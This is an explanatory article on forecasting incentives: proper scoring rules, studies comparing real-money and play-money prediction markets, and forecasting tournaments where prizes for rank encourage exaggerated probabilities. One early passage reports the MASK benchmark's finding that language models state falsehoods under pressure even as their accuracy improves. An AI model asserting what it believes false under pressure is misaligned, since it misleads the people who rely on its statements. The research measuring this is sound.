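# Do Stakes Make Forecasters More Honest? Evidence from People and AI Systems

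## What honesty, accuracy and stakes mean in forecasting

A probability forecast is a number that expresses how likely an uncertain event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a ceasefire holds until March. Weather services, banks and, more recently, AI systems produce these forecasts, and other people act on them. A stake is anything the forecaster gains or loses depending on the forecast, such as money, reputation, a place in a ranking or, for an AI model, the reward in its training. Many people assume that stakes keep forecasters honest. They expect a pundit who has to bet on a prediction to stop exaggerating and give the probability they actually believe.

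This assumption has some basis in theory, since under certain payment formulas a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what he or she believes. But the theory applies to a forecaster who wants only a good average score. Real forecasters may also want to win a prize, keep a client or help their own side, and they can sometimes change the event they are forecasting. In one early case, the stake itself gave forecasters a reason to say something they did not believe. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, described in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) how forecasters ended up "playing the system". He wrote that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather.

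### Honest reports and accurate reports

A report is honest if the stated probability equals what the forecaster believes. It is accurate if it scores well against what happens, whether or not the forecaster believed it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called the match between judgement and forecast "consistency" and the match between forecast and observation "quality".

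Honesty and accuracy can occur separately in forecasting. Suppose a farmer trusts his almanac and tells his neighbours that there is a 90% chance of a dry week. If it pours, his forecast was honest but inaccurate. An analyst might think the consensus forecast for inflation is wrong but copy it every month because she won't lose her job for agreeing with everyone else. If the consensus is better than her own judgement, she may be accurate for years without ever reporting what she believes.

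The difference between honesty and accuracy makes the question hard to study. Researchers can use outcomes to measure how accurate a forecaster was, but not to find out what the forecaster believed, so a good track record doesn't prove that the forecaster was honest.

Accuracy and honesty are also distinct in language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured them separately, comparing what models assert under pressure with what they answer when a prompt asks for their beliefs. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87%), but larger models still made false statements under pressure. None of the leading models in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. These figures describe models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about later ones, but they show that a developer can greatly improve a model's accuracy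 without improving its honesty.

For AI, the meaning of "belief" is a further difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true. In those cases, a model is dishonest if it states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetent if it states a falsehood it assesses as true. Without such insight, honesty has no workable definition. Researchers can therefore check an AI forecast for honesty only some of the time, although anyone can check its accuracy once the event is over.

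### What a stake can change

A stake may make a forecaster work harder, reading one more document or running the model again. It may also change who forecasts, by giving informed people a reason to take part and uninformed people a reason to stay out. It can also make posturing expensive. A politician who announces certain victory might lose a lot of money if they had to bet on it at odds that matched their stated certainty, but without a bet they lose nothing.

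Hard work and candour are different things, and John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp, treated them as separate problems. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled a paper he had published in 1956 about a client who pays a weatherman for probabilities. The client wants the weatherman to state his real probabilities. The client also wants him to carry out every experiment that the client would think worth its cost. McCarthy's answer to the problem of effort was drastic: in effect, sell the weatherman the business, and add a fair side bet on the weather. Once the whole gain from better forecasts is his, he will do all the research that pays for itself. Candour comes far cheaper in the theory, where any payment of the right shape will do, however small. (McCarthy added that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error in the paper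 affecting the case of just two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue.)

Stakes can also do harm. If only the best of fifty forecasters wins a prize, a cautious and sincere one will usually finish behind somebody who made extreme forecasts and got lucky, so forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. If forecasters can lose their jobs for a conspicuous blunder but not for a dull forecast, they are safer staying near everyone else's number. Meteorologists use the word "hedging" for any difference, in either direction, between what a forecaster believes and what they report. Someone with enough money on an event can also try to bring it about.

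### Scores that reward the true belief

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if the forecaster's expected score is best when she reports her true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy's 1956 paper with the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper.

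The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly double these numbers.)

The proof that this score is strictly proper takes only a few lines. Say the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. As she sees it, the event will happen with probability *q* and cost her (1 − *p*)², or fail to happen with probability 1 − *q* and cost her *p*². Her expected loss is therefore

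*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*qp* + *p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on what she believes, so her report cannot change it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero if she reports her belief and positive if she reports anything else, so honesty is her single best policy. Even a badly mistaken forecaster expects to score best by reporting what she believes.

When stakes are small, a forecaster loses little by slightly misreporting her belief. If she believes an event is 70% likely, her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.22 if she reports 60%. If she is paid $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, shading the report by ten points costs her one dollar on average, and shading it by five points costs 25 cents. The loss is also hard to detect, because three times in ten the event doesn't happen and the false report of 60% scores better than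 the true one. She would need roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before her average loss from reporting 60% was two standard errors above zero.

Research pays much better. A forecaster who begins at 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. If an afternoon's reading will move her to either 90% or 10%, her expected loss falls to 0.09, which makes the afternoon worth $16 on the same terms. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that under any proper rule an honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of her belief. Evidence that might push her belief either way therefore never lowers what she expects to earn, and under a strictly proper rule it raises it. So a modest payment may be enough to make someone study a question but far too little to stop them from shading the answer.

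The other common choice, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, usually with a minus sign so that it counts as a loss. The expected loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Setting its derivative to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which holds only at *p* = *q*, so this score is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the log score, respectively.

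A simpler idea would be to charge the forecaster the plain distance between report and outcome, so that a forecast of 70% costs 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. This linear score looks fair and works badly. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected losses under the three rules (with natural logarithms) are:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
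| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 70% (the true belief) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and log scores, the loss is smallest at a forecast of 70%. Under the linear score, it keeps falling as the forecast rises to 100%, and for a belief below 50% it would keep falling as the forecast drops to 0%. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasters under the linear score always do better by reporting 0 or 1 instead of their actual belief, unless that belief is exactly 50%. Brier had warned that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". That is true under his score, but under the linear score the same forecaster would be following the best available strategy,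 and an organiser who chose it would be rewarding people for claiming certainty.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters may have been sincere, but those probabilities were too high. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but dishonest, by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day despite being able to tell wet days from dry ones. A calibration check would miss this, but the forecaster would get a worse Brier score than by reporting what they believed. In Brier's example of ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, while an unvarying forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

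### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds for a forecaster who cares only about her expected score, but most people also care about other things, such as risk. If the forecaster again receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, but values money by its square root, each extra dollar matters slightly less to her than the last. Her best report for a belief of 70% is then about 65%, because moving towards the middle makes the payment less variable. A forecaster who cares about rank has different reasons to depart from her belief. Organisers can also make a proper rule improper by accident. Gneiting and Raftery warn that rescaling a score against a reference forecast, a common practice in meteorology, generally has this effect, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

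The forecaster must also have no other interest in the event and no interest in being believed. Someone whose house stands on a flood plain may sensibly bet on a flood she thinks unlikely, as insurance. Or suppose that clients like bold calls, and that each percentage point of exaggeration brings the forecaster 20 cents in extra business. On the payment terms already described, exaggerating by *d* points costs *d*² cents in expected score and brings in 20*d* cents. The most profitable exaggeration is ten points, which costs a dollar and brings in two. If the client doubles the stake, it falls to five points. Raising the stake further shrinks it in proportion but never to zero, because a small enough exaggeration always costs less than it brings in, however little the forecaster gains per point.

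Outside motives can also encourage honesty. McCarthy suggested in his letter that society may often function better than such theories predict, because people want to do what others expect of them regardless of the reward. If he is right, many forecasters would be honest with nothing at stake, and paying them would improve honesty less than the theorem implies.

The forecaster must also understand that honest reports earn more, or trust whoever says so. Neither can be assumed, since explaining how the payment worked made reports less truthful in one laboratory test.

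Finally, the forecaster must have no influence over the event. The proof assumes that *q* stays the same whatever she says or does. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956 as the fourth of his assumptions, that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work on scoring rules also relies on it. The condition is reasonable for rain but much less so for elections, bank runs or company sales. When it fails, a strictly proper rule can reward a false report, as Chan (2022) proves in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

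### Training and markets

A language model can't be paid for a good score, so scores usually affect it through reinforcement learning, which is training that makes its higher-scoring outputs more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question eight times and scored the eight probabilities against what had happened. They then adjusted the model so that attempts with above-average scores became more likely and the rest less likely. This changes the model's forecasts whether or not it has any desire for a high score. Because the adjustment depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, it favours accurate reports even if they aren't sincere.

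People in a prediction market earn money by trading contracts on whether events will happen. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 60 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has reason to keep buying until the price nears 70 cents. Some markets set their prices with a formula based on the log score. The online post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains that a trader's expected earnings in these markets are proportional to the information the trader brings. Someone who knows no more than the price already reflects can expect to earn nothing.

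## Real money and play money compared on the same events

If traders forecast well because they fear losing money, a market that trades in play money should do worse than one that trades in dollars. Traders cannot cash out play money, though it may bring them rank or small prizes. Websites had been running play-money markets on films, sport and current affairs for several years before *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared one of them with a real-money exchange on the same football games. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had made this comparison outside a laboratory.

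### One football season on two exchanges

TradeSports, a betting exchange in Ireland, let its customers trade contracts worth 100 if a team won and 0 if it lost, using money they had deposited. NewsFutures, a US site, offered equivalent contracts for play money. It gave each new trader a small allowance and topped up anyone whose balance fell too low. A few skilled traders had built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, and every month the richest could bid for a few real prizes worth a few hundred dollars. (Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in the result.)

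The experiment covered 208 US National Football League games over 14 weeks in late 2003. For each game, the researchers took each market's last price before noon on game day as its forecast. The traders did not know anyone was recording their prices. A typical game drew about 100 traders on NewsFutures and $7,530 in trades on TradeSports, from which the researchers inferred a similar number of traders.

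They also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, an online contest with 1,947 human entrants. The contest awarded 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability placed on the losing team. This is a sign-reversed, rescaled Brier score, so it is also strictly proper. A 90% forecast for a team earned 96 points if that team won and lost 224 points if it didn't.

| Average per game | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Average of the contestants' forecasts |
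|---|---|---|---|
| Probability placed on the loser (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Root mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Contest points (higher is better) | 12.41 | 12.43 | 9.32 |
| Logarithm of the winner's probability (closer to zero is better) | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.649 |

The two markets were almost equally accurate on every measure. To test whether chance could explain the tiny gaps between them, researchers randomly swapped the two markets' forecasts 10,000 times. For squared error, about 99% of these shuffles produced a larger gap than the real one. NewsFutures ranked 11th in the contest and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks, and they finished the 21-week season 6th and 8th. The average of the contestants' own forecasts came 39th.

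However, one season was too short to show a small advantage for either market. Their prices for the same game differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. If one market's price had been exactly the right probability for every game, the other's expected Brier score would have been worse by the average squared gap between their prices, about 0.002. Over 208 games, luck alone would typically move the difference in scores by about 0.003. The better market's expected lead would have reached two standard errors only after about 1,900 games, or roughly seven seasons.

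The other tests were also inconclusive. A trader who used NewsFutures prices to pick bets on TradeSports would have made 4.8%, and one who did the reverse would have made 8.0%. Since both strategies would have been profitable, the results suggest that the best forecast lay between the two prices.

### Whether two forces offset each other

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues wrote that a prediction market has to motivate people to reveal what they think, motivate them to look for information, and combine their opinions. They thought real money was probably better than play money at motivating people to look for information, as the number of analysts on Wall Street suggests. People also tend to bet more when they are more confident, which gives their better-founded opinions more weight.

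But real money also gives more weight to rich people, who may have inherited their money or earned it at something other than forecasting. On a play-money exchange, people can become rich only by predicting correctly. The authors speculated that play money might therefore combine opinions better, and that this offset the weaker incentive to do research.

The researchers did not measure either effect, and a draw would also be likely if neither mattered much. Newspapers and television covered every team in detail, so traders on both sites could easily learn most of what there was to know. The researchers argued that the markets had not simply copied the bookmakers' odds, since their prices differed. That is reasonable, but prices three points apart could still rest mostly on the same public information.

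Both halves of the explanation are open to doubt. If play money passes to the people who forecast best, a play-money market should become more accurate over time. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008), in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, looked for this improvement in the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money game about box-office takings. Across 567 films released between 1999 and 2002, the average error in predicting opening weekends was 37% in the first year, 30% in the second, 33% in the third and 36% in the fourth. But the game also grew from about 350,000 registered traders in 1999 to more than a million by 2003, so newcomers may have offset any improvement among experienced traders.

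The other doubt is whether wealth is such a poor guide to whose opinion deserves weight. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which each trader starts with an opinion and then decides how much effort to spend checking it. Traders with more to invest have more to lose from a wrong bet, so they do more research, then buy more contracts and move the price further. Traders with extreme opinions do no research, because they do not expect any evidence to change their minds. A few rich traders can move the price towards the truth even if many others are biased, provided that the rich did not start with worse opinions than everyone else. If this is right, real money helps with both research and weighting, and the play-money market's advantage in combining opinions may be small.

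Play-money traders do seem to pay attention to news, though. In *Event Studies in Real- and Play-Money Prediction Markets*, Slamka, Soukhoroukova and Spann (2008) tested whether researchers could measure an event's effect from price movements around it. They got valid results with both real and play money.

### Comparisons outside football

E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz soon repeated the comparison on a wider range of events, again using TradeSports as the real-money market. They used a sequential test, which adds up the evidence as observations come in. According to Gruca and colleagues, real and play money were equally accurate on baseball, basketball and hockey, but real money was significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day. Real money was also more accurate on a small, mixed set of other events that included tennis, golf and politics.

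Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that traders on both kinds of site start from a good forecast of a hockey game because anyone can look up a bookmaker's odds. For other events there may be no odds to copy, and people who know something useful will take it to the market that pays. They also thought that play-money markets suffered from keeping losing traders, who would eventually run out of cash and leave a real-money market. NewsFutures gave its losing traders more play money.

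The film study was partly a test of this idea outside team sports. Gruca and colleagues compared box-office forecasts for 19 films on the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange and the Iowa Electronic Market, a small real-money exchange run by a university. The average error was 31% for play money and 41% for real money, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). For *Tears of the Sun*, a 2003 war film, the Iowa price implied an 87% chance that takings would pass $60 million in four weeks, but they came to $41 million. The night before the film opened, the winning contract, which paid a dollar, sold for about three cents.

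But nobody outside a university could have done so, because the Iowa film markets admitted only students and staff. In about half of them, all the traders were business students who had received $5 or $10 to trade with and had to make at least two trades for a course. They could not lose their own money unless they chose to add some. So this comparison is between a large crowd of film enthusiasts and a small group of students with very little at stake, and it provides little evidence about the effect of larger sums.

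Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, objected to comparisons between platforms because different sites attract different trading behaviour and may define an event differently. They instead analysed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, a New Zealand exchange that offered real-money and play-money contracts on the same site. When they pooled all the events, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. When they compared only contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The matched result is the better evidence because the pooled figure mixes the effect of the currency with the difficulty of the questions.

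The stakes that produced this advantage were small. According to NZ Initiative's *Kalshi's billion-dollar rise shows what iPredict couldn't achieve in NZ*, accounts with five or ten dollars in them were common, and traders could at first deposit no more than $2,000. A few dollars may be enough to make people pay attention. Alternatively, better-informed people may have preferred the real-money contracts, in which case the money would have changed who traded rather than how carefully people thought.

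### What changes along with the currency

None of these comparisons randomly assigned traders to real or play money, and people who choose to risk their own money on a gambling site probably differ from people who sign up for a free game. Trading volume also differs, and a busy play-money market may forecast better than a quiet real-money one because more people correct its mistakes, as may have happened with the films. Play-money traders can also have something at stake. The best NewsFutures traders could win prizes, although the site's top-ups meant that nobody had much to lose. The football result therefore compares money at risk with a mixture of small prizes, rank and enjoyment, and nobody has shown that a market would do as well with no reward.

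A field experiment during the 2006 football World Cup came closer to isolating the effect of payment. Weinhardt and Luckner (2007), in *How to pay traders in information markets*, paid three groups of prediction-market traders under different schemes. Tying pay to performance did not necessarily improve the forecasts. The most accurate group competed for payments based on rank, a result Weinhardt and Luckner attribute to the traders' dislike of risk. This suggests that the form of a reward can matter as much as whether it is real money, although the result comes from a single tournament.

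### The large markets in 2026

Real-money markets have become far larger since these studies. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, handled $338 million of purchases in its election markets over about a month before the 2024 vote. Its main rival, the blockchain-based Polymarket, took roughly $3.6 billion on the presidential winner alone. If money at risk improves forecasts, these two should now be much more accurate than any play-money market.

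Servan-Schreiber, who later founded the play-money market Hypermind, argues that they are not. In an opinion piece reposted by Jewish World Review, he writes that he has "made a living off prediction markets for 25 years", so he is again assessing his own product. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analysed 1,141 Hypermind markets that had closed since 2014. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting balance and no top-ups, and its best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their play-money profits. Prizes for these markets totalled €72,000, about €63 per market.

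Halfway through each market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119. An independent project, Brier.fyi, calculated scores of 0.165 for 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi markets. Many of Kalshi's worst results were in sport, which Hypermind hardly covers. When Servan-Schreiber reweighted the figures to match Hypermind's mix of subjects, Polymarket's score improved to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

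These numbers come from different questions asked in different years, so a lower Brier score may only mean that the questions were easier. The scoring method can also favour Hypermind. More than a third of its markets had three or more possible outcomes, and Servan-Schreiber scored each outcome as a separate yes-or-no forecast. In a race with ten candidates, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each candidate 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% on a single yes-or-no question. The scoring method can't fully explain Hypermind's result, because its two-outcome markets alone averaged about 0.125 over their lifetimes. The data support little more than Servan-Schreiber's own conclusion that the three are "in the same ballpark", and he calls the comparison only suggestive.

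He puts more trust in calibration, which he considers an intrinsic property of a platform that does not depend on having the same questions. The average gap between price and frequency was 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. But calibration varies a good deal even within a single exchange. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and much less so near its end. Combined bets on several games were overpriced throughout, and more so the more games they included. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, also treats calibration as dependent on the subject, the time left and the amount traded. A comparison at the halfway point may therefore measure Kalshi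 when it is best calibrated, and it cannot establish that the platforms are equally reliable in general.

Researchers who do not run an exchange have compared the large markets with other forecasts. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tested Kalshi's forecasts of US economic data published since 2022. For headline inflation, Kalshi's median forecast on the day of release missed by 0.063 percentage points on average, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the differences for core inflation and unemployment were not significant.

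The interest rate decision that Kalshi traders rated most likely on the day of each Federal Reserve meeting was correct for every meeting in the sample. They did better than interest-rate futures only because of the September 2024 meeting, when they leaned towards the half-point cut that the central bank then made. Futures traders also risk real money, so this result is not evidence that real money produces better forecasts than play money. The trade publication InGame reports a study in which Polymarket traders beat Wall Street analysts at predicting company earnings. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes another in which expert forecasters beat Polymarket and a combination of the two did best.

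Results from the 2024 presidential election seem to favor real money. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used trading records that Kalshi supplied. In the last month of the race, Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better). Three statistical models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, a real-money exchange that limited each person to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

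One would expect this order if larger stakes improved forecasts, but it rests on a single event. The markets gave Donald Trump a 57 to 60% chance, the models gave him about 50%, and he won. Had he lost, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33, worse than the models' 0.25. Across nineteen Senate races, a broader test, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the best model 0.094. In 24 House races, which attracted only $236,000 in total, Kalshi did clearly worse than the model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight (0.241 against 0.192). Crane and Strumpf think the lack of money explains this, but concede that six days of trading are too few to rule out a bad week.

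### Accurate prices and honest traders

Traders buy and sell contracts without stating what they believe. Someone who buys a contract at 60 cents may think the event has a 61% chance or a 99% chance, and the purchase looks the same. She may also be insuring herself against the event, supporting her own side, or planning to resell the contract at a higher price. A trader who knows something important has a reason to hide it until she has finished buying.

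The price also doesn't have to match traders' average belief, a result Siemroth cites from the economist Charles Manski. For example, suppose 100 traders have equal budgets and each bets everything on the side they think is underpriced. Sixty of them think an event has a 65% chance and forty think it has a 5% chance. Their average belief is 41%, but the price settles at 60 cents because 60% of the money is on "yes". If the event's true chance is 60%, the price is correct even though none of the traders believes that figure.

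Kalshi's records from 2024 suggest that a market can be accurate even when many of its traders bet on what they would like to happen. Crane and Strumpf found that people who made just one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns of any group. Casual traders were more likely to back the party their area favored. Those who had made more than 100 trades did not show this pattern, and they accounted for 93% of the volume. So the price depended mainly on people whose bets did not follow the politics of their area.

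The people who made a single trade also had real money at stake, but they still favoured one side. The trading records can't show whether they expected Harris to win or were spending a few dollars to support her. On PredictIt in 2016, where the cap kept heavy traders from dominating, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%. That large gap could come from partisan beliefs as easily as from partisan loyalty.

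The football experiment can't settle the matter either. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw little reason for anyone to misreport a view about a football game, except perhaps out of loyalty to a team. Since traders in both markets had hardly any motive to be dishonest, the similar results for real and play money don't show whether money would restrain someone who had such a motive.

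## Forecasting tournaments that reward rank instead of money

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same questions to many people, score the probabilities they give and publish a ranking. Entrants often risk only their rank. The best-studied example ran from 2011 to 2015, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to forecast world events. The questions ranged from naval clashes in the South China Sea to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the group with the best Brier score won.

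One of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year. The researchers therefore stood to lose a lot of money if their forecasts were inaccurate, but the volunteers who made those forecasts had almost none at stake.

### What the volunteers could win

According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project paid $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second to anyone who had forecast at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. People who returned for the second year got another $100.

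The project rewarded accuracy with status. Leaderboards displayed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental group. After the first year, the project also named the best five people from each of its twelve groups, about 2% of the total, "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. The title came with a paid trip to a superforecaster conference (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). The project chose superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of the season (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

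The rank of forecasters who stated probabilities depended on their Brier scores, on the original scale from 0 to 2. The project averaged these scores over all the days a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score. Anyone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group, and so had a reason to skip questions unless they thought they could beat the median.

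Most of the volunteers spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and some spent more than ten, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). At ten hours a week over a nine-month season, the $250 fee comes to about 65 cents an hour, and volunteers would have received the same fee for far less work. They were also well calibrated. Across 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, they were on average 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

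But these forecasters were unusual. The project required a university degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, and nearly two thirds of the early recruits had some postgraduate training. It also never paid a comparison group for accuracy, so nobody knows what money would have added. The researchers instead varied training and teamwork, which greatly improved accuracy while the rewards stayed much the same. In the last week of first-year questions, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.31, and teams trained in probability had 0.19.

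### Markets against polls

The project also ran prediction markets. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market or to a "prediction poll", where they entered probabilities alone or in teams. Random assignment avoided a weakness of the comparisons between real-money and play-money exchanges, where traders had chosen their own site. The two groups forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers ranked traders by their market earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores.

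Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the researchers left superforecasters out of the comparison, so they can't explain the polls' advantage.

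In a follow-up that included elite forecasters, Atanasov and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference between markets and team polls. Small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of ordinary ones under both systems, so the choice of forecasters seems to have mattered more than the choice of system.

### Asking traders what they believe

In the project's third season, researchers randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market. Because a market price doesn't reveal what any one trader believes, they required the volunteers to state the probability of the event, from 0 to 100, before placing each order. The traders competed for a place on the leaderboard and received a flat $250 gift card if they traded on at least 25 questions. They had no incentive to make the stated probability accurate.

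The researchers then compared prices with stated beliefs on 113 yes-or-no questions, using about 37,000 completed trades. They had used data from an earlier season to decide how to combine the beliefs, so they did not fit the method to these questions.

| Forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth of beliefs | 0.249 |
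| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.210 |

The last step, called extremizing, turns an average of 70% into about 84%. It helps because each person knows only part of the evidence, so each is sensibly cautious. If many people with different evidence lean the same way, their combined evidence supports a more confident forecast than any of them would give alone.

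The difference between 0.227 and 0.210, equivalent to putting 66.3% or 67.6% on the right answer, could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But the average of the price and the combined belief was significantly more accurate than the price alone (p = 0.004), and it was better on 85% of the questions. The traders' unrewarded statements therefore contained information that the price did not fully reflect. The beliefs were most useful months before a question closed and when few people were trading, while prices did better near the end.

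In 16% of orders, the trader accepted a price that would lose money on average if her stated belief was correct, such as paying 65 for a contract that she thought had a 45% chance of paying 100. This could mean that some stated beliefs were careless or insincere. But it was more common when traders were reversing an earlier position (28%) than when they were opening a new one (13%), so some of them were probably just taking a profit.

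In these studies, educated volunteers forecast carefully for rank, curiosity and a flat fee, which makes it hard to argue that people need money at risk to forecast well. As with the football markets, the evidence on whether they reported their beliefs honestly is much weaker, because hardly anyone has a reason to misstate the chance that Iran will test a missile before May. The one obvious reason to do so was the tournament's reward for finishing ahead of others.

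### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best (lowest) Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 60%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. Now suppose one of them says 100% instead. If the event happens, she scores 0 and the others score 0.16 (on the scale from 0 to 1), so she wins outright. If it doesn't happen, she comes last. Saying 100% raises her chance of the prize from 10% to 60%, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40.

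Reporting 61% would have given her the same chance of beating nine honest rivals as reporting 100%. Paying everyone for their scores as well would hardly discourage her from exaggerating. If each forecaster also received $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, moving from 60% to 61% would cost her one cent on average, so any prize above two cents would make it worthwhile.

Her rivals can work this out too. If all ten say 100%, any one of them can switch to 0% and have a 40% chance of winning alone. The contest is stable when six people say 100% and four say 0%. The six share a 60% chance of winning and the four share a 40% chance, so each person is back to a one in ten chance and nobody gains by changing their answer. The average report is still 60%, which all ten believe but none of them reports. An organiser who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong, although the expected Brier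 score of the individual forecasts would be twice as bad as that of honest ones.

Real forecasters disagree with each other and may care about both their scores and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled this situation mathematically in 2007, and Witkowski and colleagues summarise their work. In the model, two forecasters each report a probability for one event, and each values a mix of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. When they care about rank, they typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

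Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead and the other still says 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

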